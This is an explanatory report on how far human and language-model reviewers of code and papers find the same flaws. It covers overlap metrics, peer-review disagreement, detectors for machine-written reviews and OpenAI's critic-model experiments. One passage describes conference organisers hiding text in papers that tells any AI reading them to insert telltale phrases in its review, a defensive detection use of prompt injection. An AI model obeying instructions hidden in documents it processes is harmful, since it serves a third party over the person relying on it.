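# Overlap between flaws found by human and language-model reviewers of code and papers

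## What it means to review code or a paper for flaws

In code review and peer review, someone other than the author reads a change before it goes into a program, or a paper before it goes into a journal, and writes down what is wrong with it. Until recently, only people did this. Language models now review the same code changes and papers, and what they add depends on whether they notice the same flaws as people or different ones.

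In this report, a flaw is something wrong with the work or missing from it, whether or not anyone notices. A machine reviewer is a language model that writes criticisms of code or papers, with or without tools such as file access and web search.

### How people review code

Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, trace systematic code review to 1976, when Fagan introduced the inspection meeting. A moderator led a program's designer, coder and tester through its code with a checklist, and the code could not go to the next stage until someone had verified the repairs. Fagan reported that in some cases inspections caught up to 80% of errors before testing began. Most teams have since replaced the meeting with a quicker form of review.

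Programmers now review code through pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a code base that others review before it goes in. A programmer takes up a task, say a bug report, edits a separate copy of the code and uploads the result with a title and a short description. Automated checks build the software and run its tests. Then the author, a manager or a bot picks one or more reviewers, ideally people who know that part of the program. The reviewers see the changed lines next to the old ones and attach comments to particular lines. They then approve the change, reject it or ask for revisions. If they ask for revisions, the author adds them to the same pull request and the review starts again. The process generally takes between a few hours and a day.

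Code reviewers often have little information about a change. In a set of 333,001 pull requests that Kamalı and colleagues cite, 34% had an empty description. Across five large projects, 64.7% of pull requests went through review without a single comment. When reviewers do comment, they mostly comment on something other than bugs. At Microsoft, only 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, and at Mozilla, 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that were then approved. These figures come from separate studies that counted differently, so they can't be combined into one miss rate, but they show that approval is weak evidence that code is free of bugs. Reviewers also use comments to teach colleagues and keep the code readable, so a machine reviewer that only looks for bugs will differ from them for reasons unrelated to skill.

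### How people review papers

Peer review is slower and comes with more instructions. At NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, reviewers first bid on the submissions they would like to read, and the organisers assign papers partly by those bids, according to the *Main Track Handbook* (2026). The main text can be at most nine pages. Authors can add appendices and code, but reviewers need not read this supplementary material. Reviewers should support their criticisms with evidence, for instance by naming the earlier work if they say a paper is not novel. NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026), which cover a parallel track on the same timetable, gave reviewers from 29 May to 25 June to write their reviews. Authors then respond in writing, the reviewers discuss the paper, and the area chair overseeing its review recommends a decision.

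*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) includes the form that reviewers filled in for the 2021 conference. The form had fields for a summary, a free-text review, the paper's limitations, a rating from 1 to 10, the hours spent and a confidence score from 1 to 5. Only reviewers who chose 5 for confidence declared that they had carefully checked the mathematics and other details. Those who chose 3, "fairly confident", acknowledged that they had not, so a reviewer could complete the form properly without checking a paper's proofs.

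Journals ask reviewers for much the same, with fewer formalities. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, collected the public reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The papers had about three human reviews each and averaged 8,820 words of main text. To compare the reviews, they split them into items, each a single criticism of one aspect of the paper. The median human review had seven items, with a range of one to 72. Authors had submitted source code with 74% of the papers, but it is unclear how many reviewers opened it. One of the scientists recruited to judge the reviews reported not regularly opening submitted code because it takes too long.

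### How a language model does the same job

The simplest set-up is one prompt and one answer. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extracted the text of a paper from its PDF and gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, instructions followed by the title, abstract, captions and main text. In a single pass, GPT-4 wrote feedback under four headings: significance and novelty, reasons to accept, reasons to reject, and suggestions. It received no source code and could not look anything up.

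Kim and colleagues built something closer to a working reviewer. They ran each of three frontier models of December 2025 (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) as an agent, meaning that the model acts in steps and reads the result of each step before taking the next. The agent had the manuscript, the figures, the supplementary files and the authors' code, along with a command line, a file editor, a task list and web search. The experimenters blocked the publishers' sites from the search so that the agent could not retrieve the human reviews. They instructed the agent to read everything, run the code where possible, search the literature, list candidate criticisms and then check each one for correctness. It could return up to five items, the most important first, or none. Each item consisted of a claim and quoted evidence.

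Reviewing a paper about simulating molecules, one such agent traced a central step of the method into the code. It found that the code passed a matrix straight to a standard solver, and reported that the solver failed in a small test with an ill-behaved matrix. Few human reviewers would go that far. But the cap of five items limits how much of a seven-item human review the agent could reproduce.

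The range is similar for code. At one end, the model gets only the changed lines and a request for comments. At the other, an agent works inside the whole code base, follows the change into other files and runs the tests.

The distinction between human and language-model reviewers is also becoming less clear. NeurIPS forbids its reviewers to share submissions with language models it has not approved, but in its *2026 AI-Assisted Reviewing Experiment* (2026) the organisers supply one. For each paper, they randomly assign each participating reviewer to work unassisted, to consult a model freely or to consult it with structured guidance. Anyone who later uses a 2026 review as an example of unaided human judgment will need to know which condition it was written under.

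### Found, missed and imagined flaws

A hypothetical function that returns the average value of a shop's orders between two dates has four bugs. A human and a language model review it separately.

| Bug | Human | Machine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| It crashes when there are no orders in the period | reports it | reports it | both find it |
| It adds euros to dollars without converting | reports it | misses it | only the human finds it |
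| It leaves out orders placed on the last day | misses it | reports it | only the machine finds it |
| It counts refunded orders at full value | misses it | misses it | neither finds it |

The human catches the currency bug because she remembers that the shop started selling in dollars last month, which nobody wrote down in the code. The machine catches the missing day because it tries the function on a small example. A miss is a real flaw that a reviewer does not report. Each reviewer has two misses here, and one of those flaws is missed by both.

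Now suppose the machine also reports that the function never checks whether the start date comes before the end date, when the function's first line does that. This item has no row in the table because there is no such bug. An item that reports a nonexistent flaw is a false criticism, and humans write these too. Finally, suppose the human asks for a clearer variable name. She may well be right, but the point is too minor to be useful. Reviewers call such an item a nitpick.

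Kim and colleagues report a similar false criticism from a real review. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted a paper on future air pollution in China for not dealing with a known bias in climate models. An expert replied that the manuscript describes a correction, and gave the line numbers. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the agent's limited memory. When its working record grows too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary, and details get lost. If they are right, the extra files that help an agent find more flaws also lengthen its record, which makes false criticisms more likely.

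The table was easy to fill in because the example came with a list of its bugs. Real code and papers have no such list, so the last row can't be filled in, because nobody reports a flaw that everybody misses. The two middle rows are also hard to interpret. When only the machine raises a point, the human may have missed a flaw, or the machine may have reported one that doesn't exist. Someone has to check the work itself to find out which.

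### How far human reviewers disagree

Human reviewers disagree a good deal among themselves, which makes it problematic to use their reviews as the answer key for a language model's. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) look back on an experiment they ran as chairs of NeurIPS in 2014, when they sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. One committee accepted 43 papers in all and the other 44, so each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

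Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and did not tell the reviewers that a second committee existed. The committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%), and one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees that accept papers at random with probability *p* would disagree on a share 2*p*(1 − *p*) of them, or 35.1% at the actual acceptance rate of 22.7%. The real committees disagreed less often than that, but they were closer to chance than to full agreement.

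No one has run the experiment at this scale since, and *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) calls these two the only direct measurements. Huang used public review scores from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, to simulate pairs of committees, and estimated that they would have disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. When checked against the 2021 experiment, the method overestimated agreement if Huang assumed the usual four reviewers per paper, so the true disagreement rate may be somewhat higher.

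Cortes and Lawrence also asked where the disagreement comes from. They modelled each score as the sum of three parts: a quality of the paper that all its reviewers see, the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and the reviewer's own view of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Excluding harshness, the shared part accounts for 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the variance. Cortes and Lawrence call the other half subjective, but it can include more than matters of taste. If only one reviewer notices a broken proof and marks the paper down for it, the low score is also attributed to that reviewer's own view.

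These results concern verdicts, which are a poor guide to individual flaws. Two committees can see the same weakness and weigh it differently. They can also reject a paper for different reasons, and the experiment then counts them as agreeing. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs of papers with split decisions what had happened, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In other cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other had not, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work, but there is no count of these. The nearest thing to a count is for ethics, where one committee flagged 23 papers for review and the other flagged 22, with only three papers flagged by both. These numbers are small and NeurIPS reviewers are known to be unsure what to flag, but the low overlap is consistent with Kim and colleagues'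 finding that two human reviewers of the same paper mostly raise different points.

More agreement would not necessarily be better. In a hypothetical from Cortes and Lawrence, two committees both pick papers by the number of references, which would make their decisions consistent but worthless.

### Why overlap matters for a second check

Suppose a human reviewer and a machine reviewer each miss 30% of the flaws in a batch of pull requests. If their misses are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the flaws get past both. If they miss exactly the same flaws, 30% still get through, and the machine catches nothing the human missed. Each reviewer's miss rate is the same in both cases, so a team can't tell from those rates alone which case it is in.

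Human and language-model reviewers may miss some of the same flaws, because a subtle flaw is hard for anyone to see and a misleading description can mislead every reader. They may also miss different ones, since an agent will open files that a human has no time to read, and a human may remember things that are not in any file. A team that assumes their misses will differ, and reads less carefully because a machine is also reading, could end up worse off than before. Kamalı and colleagues list over-reliance on AI output among the known problems.

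Two human reviewers of the same work raise only some of the same points, so the sensible baseline for a language model's overlap with a human is the overlap between two humans. If a model raises a quarter of the points that a human raised, that number means little unless we know how many of those points a second human would have raised.

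## How the overlap between two lists of flaws is measured

Researchers arrive at a figure such as "a quarter of the points" in four steps. They split each review into items, decide which items from different reviews match, compute a rate from the matches, and compare that rate with a baseline. Their choices in these steps can change the result by more than the difference between a human and a machine reviewer.

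### Splitting reviews into items

Kim and colleagues split the human reviews into single criticisms by hand, using the numbering or paragraph breaks with which reviewers usually separate their points. The machine reviews were already divided into items. Liang and colleagues had reviews of 4,805 papers, too many to split by hand, so they used GPT-4 to extract a list of criticisms from each review. Two of the researchers checked the lists against 639 reviews and found that 97.7% of the listed comments were correct and that the lists contained 96.0% of the comments they should have.

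Splitting reviews into separate items produces few outright errors, but someone has to decide how finely to split them, and that decision can change the measured overlap between the same two reviews. Suppose a human writes one paragraph saying that an experiment had too few participants, no control group and the wrong statistical test, then four paragraphs that each raise one other problem. A machine reviewer lists only the first three problems, as separate items. If we split the human review by paragraph, the machine matches one of five items (20%). If we split it by problem, the machine matches three of seven (43%).

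### Deciding which items match

Kim and colleagues break an item into three components. The target is the part of the work the reviewer points at, such as a figure, an equation or a function in the code. The criticism is what the reviewer says is wrong with it. The evidence is whatever the reviewer cites in support. Any two items then fall into one of four categories. The table below extends one of their examples. The first reviewer wrote, "Figure 2 has no error bars, although the methods section mentions three runs."

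| Second reviewer's item | Category | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| "The introduction leaves out earlier work." | different target | no |
| "The colours in Figure 2 are hard to tell apart." | same target, different criticism | no |
| "Figure 2 lacks error bars, although the supplement lists standard deviations." | same target and criticism, different evidence | yes |
| "Figure 2 needs error bars, since the methods section mentions three runs." | same target, criticism and evidence | yes |

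Kim and colleagues drew the line between the second and third rows because the scientists who judged the reviews treated overlap that way in their written comments. The measured overlap depends heavily on where the line goes. One machine reviewer covered 64.2% of a human's items when any item on the same target counted, but 27.1% when the criticism also had to be the same.

Liang and colleagues used a scale instead. GPT-4 received two lists of comments, paired those that seemed to match, and rated each pair from 5 ("somewhat related") to 10. GPT-4 was too lenient, so Liang and colleagues kept only pairs rated 7 ("strongly related") or higher. Two comments can be strongly related without making the same criticism, so we can't compare percentages from Liang and colleagues with those from Kim and colleagues to tell whether overlap rose or fell between 2023 and 2026.

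### Several rates from one comparison

Suppose a human review has 25 items and a machine review has 4, which makes 100 possible pairs, and suppose five of those pairs match. Two of the machine's items each match two human items and a third matches one other, so the five pairs involve five of the human's items and three of the machine's.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pair rate | 5 matching pairs out of 100 | 5% |
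| Coverage of the machine's items by the human | 3 out of 4 | 75% |
| Coverage of the human's items by the machine | 5 out of 25 | 20% |
| Jaccard index | 3 shared criticisms out of 24 distinct ones | 12.5% |

The pair rate is the share of all possible pairs that match. Coverage, which Liang and colleagues call the hit rate, is the share of one reviewer's items that have a match in the other's list. Each list has its own coverage, and the two figures can differ widely when one list is much longer. The Jaccard index is the number of items the two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. In the example, the five matching pairs amount to three shared criticisms. Only the human made another 20, and only the machine made one more, for a total of 24, so the index is 3/24.

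Someone could truthfully report this comparison as "a human confirmed three quarters of the machine's criticisms" or as "the machine missed four fifths of what the human raised". A team that wants to add a machine to a human review should look at the machine's one unmatched criticism, since that is all the machine would contribute, if it is correct. The 20 human criticisms that the machine missed matter more to a team that wants to replace the human, because it would lose them.

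The pair rate is the easiest of these measures to misread, because it is low even when two reviews agree completely. Two identical lists of seven different criticisms have seven matching pairs out of 49, or 14%. Multiplying the pair rate by the length of the other list gives the average number of matches per item, which is easier to interpret. In Kim and colleagues' data, two human reviewers have a pair rate of 3.4% and a human review averages 8.8 items, so an item has on average about 0.3 matches in another human's review. This is consistent with the 25.8% coverage they report for the same reviews.

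Liang and colleagues also computed two measures related to the Jaccard index. The Szymkiewicz–Simpson coefficient is the number of shared comments divided by the length of the shorter list, and the Sørensen–Dice coefficient is the same number divided by the average length of the two lists. Their comparison between GPT-4 and human reviewers came out much the same on every measure, which makes their conclusion more credible, but a score on one measure still can't be compared directly with a score on another.

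### Long lists and vague items

A reviewer can raise its coverage of someone else's items by writing more. If each machine item has a 5% chance of matching a given human item, independently of the others, a list of *n* machine items covers that human item with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 19% for four items, 43% for 11 and 84% for 36, although the pair rate is 5% in each case. In practice, coverage grows more slowly than this because real matches cluster on the obvious problems.

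Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had three language models review 50 submissions to ICLR and 31 papers from *Nature Communications*. They extracted a median of 36 concerns per GPT-5 review and 11 per human review. To compare lists of different lengths fairly, they set *K* to the average number of weaknesses that a human reviewer raised for the same paper, then averaged the model's coverage of human concerns over every possible selection of *K* items from its list. If *K* is 11 and one of GPT-5's 36 items matches a human concern, that concern counts as 11/36, or 31%, covered. Most of GPT-5's lead over the human baseline disappeared after this adjustment.

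The adjustment somewhat disadvantages the machine because it treats the best and worst of the 36 items alike, whereas a reviewer with room for only 11 points would try to pick the most important ones. Liang and colleagues equalised the lengths differently. When they compared two humans, they kept only the first *N* comments from one, where *N* was the number of comments GPT-4 had made on that paper. Human reviewers tend to put their main points first, and early comments match more often, so this probably raises the human figure slightly. The control made little difference in their data. Kim and colleagues limited the machine's list in advance with their cap of five items.

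Vague items also inflate coverage. Under a lenient rule, "the evaluation should be more thorough" covers three of the other reviewer's items: a request for another dataset, a complaint about a missing comparison and a question about statistical significance. Kim and colleagues' rule makes such matches less likely because both items must have the same target, but they can still occur when the target is broad, such as "the experiments".

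### What to compare the rate with

The overlap between two human reviewers, or human-human baseline, is informative only if everything else about the comparison is the same as for the machine, including the matching rule, the list lengths and the number of reviewers. Fichtl and colleagues, for instance, hold out one human review at a time, treat it as if it were the machine's, and measure how much of the other human reviewers' pooled concerns it covers. Liang and colleagues found that 30.85% of GPT-4's comments on *Nature*-family papers had a match when compared with one human reviewer's comments, and 57.55% did when compared with those of all the paper's human reviewers. If a study compares the second figure with a baseline from two individual humans, the machine's comments will seem far closer to a human reviewer's than they are.

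A machine that reaches the human-human baseline is about as redundant as another human would be, but it may find different flaws. Its matches could all be flaws that everyone notices, while a second human's matches are spread over the whole list, and the average overlap would be the same. Editors also often choose reviewers with different expertise, so two reviewers of a paper may overlap less than two specialists in the same method would.

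The shuffled baseline checks for comments that would fit any paper. Liang and colleagues compared GPT-4's feedback on each *Nature*-family paper with human reviews of a different paper from the same journal and broad category, such as biological sciences. The share of GPT-4's comments that matched an individual reviewer's fell from 30.85% to 0.43%. For ICLR papers, shuffled within the same year, it fell from 39.23% to 3.91%. The shuffled figure is probably higher for ICLR because its papers are all about machine learning, and a comment like "test this on more datasets" applies to many of them.

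This result rules out GPT-4 having written the same review for every paper, but it is weaker evidence against vague comments. A comment such as "the discussion of the catalyst's stability is thin" would match nothing in the reviews of a paper on bird migration, but it could loosely match several precise criticisms of the catalyst paper it was written for. Within a category as broad as biological sciences, naming the paper's topic is enough to pass the test.

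### Errors in the matching

Kim and colleagues had 65,704 pairs of items to classify, so they used GPT-5.4. To estimate its error rates, they tested it on 164 pairs that they had labelled by hand. It correctly classified 61 of the 70 matches (a sensitivity of 87.1%) and 91 of the 94 non-matches (a specificity of 96.8%). Older software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning classified at most 80.5% of the pairs correctly. Answering "no match" every time would have been right for 57%.

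GPT-5.4's seemingly small error rates can inflate the measured overlap because matches are much rarer in real reviews than in the test set. Suppose that 51 of 1,000 pairs truly match. At these error rates, GPT-5.4 would recognise about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 30 of the other 949 as matches. The measured overlap would be roughly 75 pairs, or 7.5% instead of 5.1%, and about two in five of those apparent matches would be wrong.

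A correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 works backwards from the apparent rate to the true one. The apparent rate is the sum of the true matches that the model recognises and the non-matches that it marks by mistake:

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

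With an apparent rate of 7.5%, the corrected rate is (0.075 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.043 / 0.839, or 5.1%, which is Kim and colleagues' figure for pairs of one human and one machine item. An apparent rate of 3.2% becomes zero, since GPT-5.4 would mark that many pairs as matches even if none of them matched. For two humans, the correction lowers the rate from 6.0% to 3.4%. It barely changes the rate for two different machine reviewers, whose items match far more often.

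The corrected figures are imprecise because the specificity estimate depends on just three mistakes in 94 pairs. If GPT-5.4 had made one mistake, the correction would have left the 7.5% unchanged, and if it had made six, the result would have been 1.4%. Kim and colleagues include this uncertainty in their 95% intervals, which run from 0.3% to 9.0% for human-machine pairs and from 0.0% to 7.7% for pairs of humans. The order of the two rates is more reliable than their sizes, because the same formula applies to both and can't reverse their order if GPT-5.4 makes errors at the same rate on both kinds of pairs.

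Kim and colleagues say they did not test this assumption, since the 164 pairs include none between two humans. There is also reason to doubt it. In 27 of the 94 non-matches (29%), the two items were different criticisms of the same target, and a model is presumably most likely to misjudge such pairs. Only about 9% of the non-matches between two human reviewers are of this kind. If GPT-5.4's mistakes are mostly on these harder pairs, it makes fewer mistakes on human-human pairs than the formula assumes, and the true human-human rate is higher than 3.4%.

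Matching errors also distort coverage more than the pair rate. An item counts as covered if any pair containing it is marked as a match, so each extra item in the other list adds another chance of a false match. At a false-match rate of 3.2%, if mistakes are independent, an item with no true match in a list of nine would still appear covered 1 − 0.968⁹ = 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues also correct their coverage figures, but they measured errors on single pairs, not on whole lists.

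Liang and colleagues tested their matching on a more natural sample. They labelled all 12,035 pairs of comments in 760 pairs of reviews, 428 of them pairs of human reviews. GPT-4 had found 87.8% of the real matches, and 77.7% of the pairs it matched were real. It therefore returned about 13% more matches than there were (0.878 / 0.777 = 1.13). Three people labelled the same 800 pairs of comments, and any two of them agreed on 89.8% of the pairs on average. Part of GPT-4's measured error therefore comes from disagreement between people over whether two criticisms are the same.

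### Misses when the flaws are known

None of these rates can count the flaws that both reviewers missed. To count those, an experimenter needs a list of the flaws in advance, for example by planting errors in a paper on purpose. (Estimating the unseen flaws in ordinary work takes further assumptions.) With such a list, the share of flaws that get past both reviewers is

both-miss rate = *h* × *m* + covariance

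where *h* is the human's miss rate and *m* is the machine's. The covariance is positive if the two tend to miss the same flaws, negative if they tend to miss different ones, and zero if their misses are independent. It equals the correlation between their misses multiplied by √(*h*(1 − *h*) × *m*(1 − *m*)).

Suppose the human misses 70 of 100 planted errors and the machine misses 30. If their misses were independent, both would be expected to miss 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 of the errors. The square root of 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 is also 0.21, so a correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.063, which raises the expected number of errors missed by both from 21 to about 27.

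| Relation between the misses | Both miss | Only the human finds | Only the machine finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw missed by both | 0 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Independent | 21 | 9 | 49 | 21 |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 27 | 3 | 43 | 27 |
| The human misses everything the machine misses | 30 | 0 | 40 | 30 |

The machine finds 70% of the errors by itself, so the both-miss rate can't exceed 30%. The highest correlation these two miss rates allow is 0.43. A correlation of 0.3, which would count as modest in many fields, brings the both-miss rate most of the way to its limit. Compared with independence, it cuts the number of errors that the human adds to the machine's from nine to three.

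Misses can be correlated even if the two reviewers share no blind spot. Suppose half of the errors are easy, and the human misses 50% of them and the machine misses 10%. The other half are hard, with miss rates of 90% and 50%. Overall, the human misses 70% of the errors and the machine misses 30%, so both would miss 21% if their misses were independent overall. The misses are independent within each half, but both reviewers do worse on the hard errors, so the both-miss rate is 25%, the average of 5% and 45%. A researcher who plants only errors of similar difficulty will therefore tend to find less correlation than there is in ordinary work.

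The table also shows why low coverage isn't evidence that two reviewers complement each other. In the independent case, the machine finds 21 of the 30 errors that the human finds, or 70%, which is also its success rate on all the errors. Likewise, a weak machine reviewer that finds 20% of all the errors will find about 20% of those the human finds. Its coverage would be low because it finds few errors overall, not because it is especially good at finding the ones humans miss.

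### Human reviews that models helped to write

A human-human baseline requires reviews by humans, and these are getting harder to obtain at machine-learning conferences. Huang quotes an estimate that language models had substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences in the reviews for ICLR 2024. For ICLR 2026, the usual figure is 21% of reviews. According to *Скандал в света на ИИ*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa based on reporting in *Nature*, Pangram Labs, a company that detects machine-written text, checked 75,800 reviews and classified that share as entirely machine-written. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) lists this as an industry analysis without peer review, but the share would be too large to ignore even if the figure were off by a few points.

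It is unclear whether the share of reviews written by language models has kept growing. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) applied two detectors, MELD and GigaCheck, to reviews from ICLR 2025 to 2027. MELD flagged a larger share every year, but the share GigaCheck flagged barely changed. Both raise few false alarms on reviews from before 2023, of which MELD flagged at most 0.4% in any source. But MELD also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had polished without removing any of their points. Such polishing doesn't distort measurements of overlap, because the criticisms are still the human's.

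The opposite case, where a person mixes a model's criticisms with their own, is more worrying. *PeerReveal* (2026) tested its detector on reviews of 558 papers, after Claude had replaced some of the reviews' claims with claims from a machine-generated review. When half of the claims were machine-generated, the detector labelled 30.8% of the reviews as machine-generated, and an older type of detector labelled at most 7.5%. Detectors also miss reviews that a model wrote in full. The detector in *SAGE (Subjectivity-Aware Generation Estimator)* (2026) catches 81.4% of them when it is allowed to wrongly flag 5% of human reviews, but only 54.6% when it is allowed to wrongly flag 1%. Filtering out flagged reviews would therefore leave a good deal of machine-generated criticism in the baseline.

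Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, look at what reviewers criticise rather than how they write. Many of the weaknesses that current models list involve a paper's appendix, which human reviewers used to mention rarely. In posted ICLR reviews of papers with long appendices, the share of weaknesses involving the appendix was between 6% and 10.5% for the 2021 to 2025 conferences, 11.27% for ICLR 2026 and 27.60% for ICLR 2027. Ghosh and colleagues call this a correlation, not proof that models caused the rise. As a rough calculation, if the appendix was still involved in 8.4% of the weaknesses humans listed and in 62% of those models listed, the rates found in the same study, about 36% of the weaknesses posted for ICLR 2027 would have to come from models. This assumes that nothing else about papers or reviewers changed, so I would treat it only as a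 sign of the possible scale.

Even a ban on language models doesn't guarantee that humans alone wrote the reviews. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports on an experiment at ICML, another machine-learning conference, where some reviewers worked under a complete ban. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used a model anyway. The organisers had also hidden text in the papers that instructed any model reading them to include telltale phrases in its review. Authors had to review other submissions in return for submitting their own, and according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*, the hidden text caught about 2% of them. The two percentages have different denominators, but the gap suggests that the hidden text missed most of the forbidden use.

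Contamination of this kind distorts both the human-human and the human-machine rates. Kim and colleagues' pair rates are 3.4% for two humans, 5.1% for a human and a machine, and 20.9% for two machines. Suppose that 21% of the supposedly human reviews are really by machines. The apparent human-human rate would rise to 4.7% and the apparent human-machine rate to 8.4%. A new machine reviewer would seem to share many more criticisms with humans than it does, because some of its matches would be with other machines. *Twice-Told Critiques* offers some support for this in real reviews from ICLR 2026 and 2027, where two flagged reviews of the same paper overlapped more than two unflagged ones.

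The studies in this section differ in how likely their human reviews are to contain machine-written text. Liang and colleagues used ICLR reviews from 2022 and 2023, which were all due before ChatGPT came out. Kim and colleagues used papers that appeared between January 2020 and October 2025, so some of the reviews could contain machine-written criticism. Fichtl and colleagues used reviews from ICLR 2026. If the 192 reviews they treated as human are typical of that conference, about 40 of them are machine-written.

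Using older reviews creates a different problem, because a model may have been trained on them. Liang and colleagues could use reviews that were newer than GPT-4's training data, which ended in September 2021, and mostly older than ChatGPT. No such period exists for current models. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the ICLR papers and reviews from 2021 to 2024 have been public for years and are probably in the models' training data, so a model might match a human criticism because it was trained on that review. A clean test of a current model would need new human reviews, written under supervision, of papers outside the model's training data.

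## Experiments with models trained to criticise code

OpenAI has twice had people and language models criticise the same work under controlled conditions, first with summaries and then with code. It wanted to improve the ratings people give models during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. If raters overlook a bug, training rewards buggy code. A second model could help by pointing out possible flaws for raters to check, because confirming a bug is usually easier than finding it.

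### Criticising summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, studied criticism of summaries that each covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. They trained models to imitate criticisms that people had written, then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others also saw up to eight criticisms from the best model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the model, from people writing honestly, and from people who deliberately hid a flaw in their summary.

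People with the model's help found about 50% more flaws. They could have been accepting bad suggestions, so Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries to check the results. People with help found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without it. The writers considered 71% of the assisted criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra criticisms were about as accurate. The number of criticisms that were both valid and novel rose from 0.18 to 0.24 per summary, which is within the margin of error.

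These counts also give a rough idea of overlap. For every ten flaws that people found alone, people with help listed about 15, roughly ten from the model and five of their own. They therefore wrote about five fewer themselves. The model had probably already listed some of those five, but people may also have stopped looking once the list seemed long enough. The model's training also made overlap likely because, as Saunders and colleagues point out, a model that learned by imitating people was unlikely to write a criticism that none of them would have written.

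Models may also recognise flaws that they don't state. Saunders and colleagues asked the model to judge, yes or no, whether a summary was flawed, and separately asked it to name a flaw. They then generated two summaries for the same question and chose between them either by the model's yes-or-no score or by whether a person judged the model's criticism of each summary to be valid and severe. Choosing by the score gave better summaries, and this advantage did not shrink in larger models. The same method also gave better results on a logic puzzle, but worse results on addition and reading comprehension.

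The yes-or-no score may partly reflect clues other than flaws, such as the writing style of someone who often makes mistakes. But if models recognise some flaws without stating them, coverage underestimates what they can find. A different prompt or different training could then change a model's overlap with people without making it better at recognising flaws.

### Planting bugs to train a critic

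In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a model to criticise code, whereas the earlier work on summaries had used imitation. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a GPT-4 model that reads a programming question and an answer and writes a critique made up of comments on quoted lines. ChatGPT had written the answers, which were short pieces of code, mostly in Python.

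To get code with known flaws, they paid contractors to plant bugs in these answers. In one example, a function should return *n* separate empty lists. The contractor replaces `[[] for _ in range(n)]` with `[[]] * n`. The new code looks neater and prints the same result, but all *n* entries are now the same list, so adding something to one adds it to all. The contractor then describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review.

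Contractors also had to check that a critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. If it found the bug every time, they were supposed to plant a harder one. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this rule, but they say it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the critics and the researchers.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, and whether it contained at least one nitpick or false criticism. The contractor also ranked the critiques overall. McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques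 that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect this is because raters agree less about critiques when they have no known bug to look for.

Longer critiques catch more bugs but contain more nitpicks and false criticisms. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure that runs each time CriticGPT reviews something. The software inserts the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the model to pick some code and criticise it. It generates four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces another quotation onto each. After four rounds there are 4 + 3 × (2 × 4) = 28 candidate critiques. The software picks the one with the highest value of

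reward score + *c* × number of quoted passages

where *c* sets how much length counts. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0 and one with five comments has a score of 0.7. If *c* is 0.05, the short critique wins by 1.10 to 0.95. If *c* is 0.2, the long one wins by 1.7 to 1.4. The main results use a setting that gives four comments on average.

### What contractors, models and teams caught

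McAleese and colleagues tested the critics on planted bugs that they had kept out of training and on natural bugs. The natural bugs were mistakes in ChatGPT's code that an earlier rater had spotted.

The human critiques came from contractors in the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code and look things up. In the human-model teams, a contractor started from CriticGPT's critique. Contractors often kept or deleted its comments, but less often added their own. Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them, but they saw a description of the known bug.

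Most of the results appear only as bars in charts, without exact values, but the order is clear.

| Reviewer | Planted bugs caught | Critiques with false criticisms or nitpicks | Preferred to a contractor's critique on natural bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | fewest | fewest | – |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | about as many as CriticGPT | more than contractors, fewer than CriticGPT | 60.4% |
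| CriticGPT | most | fewer than ChatGPT | 62.8% |
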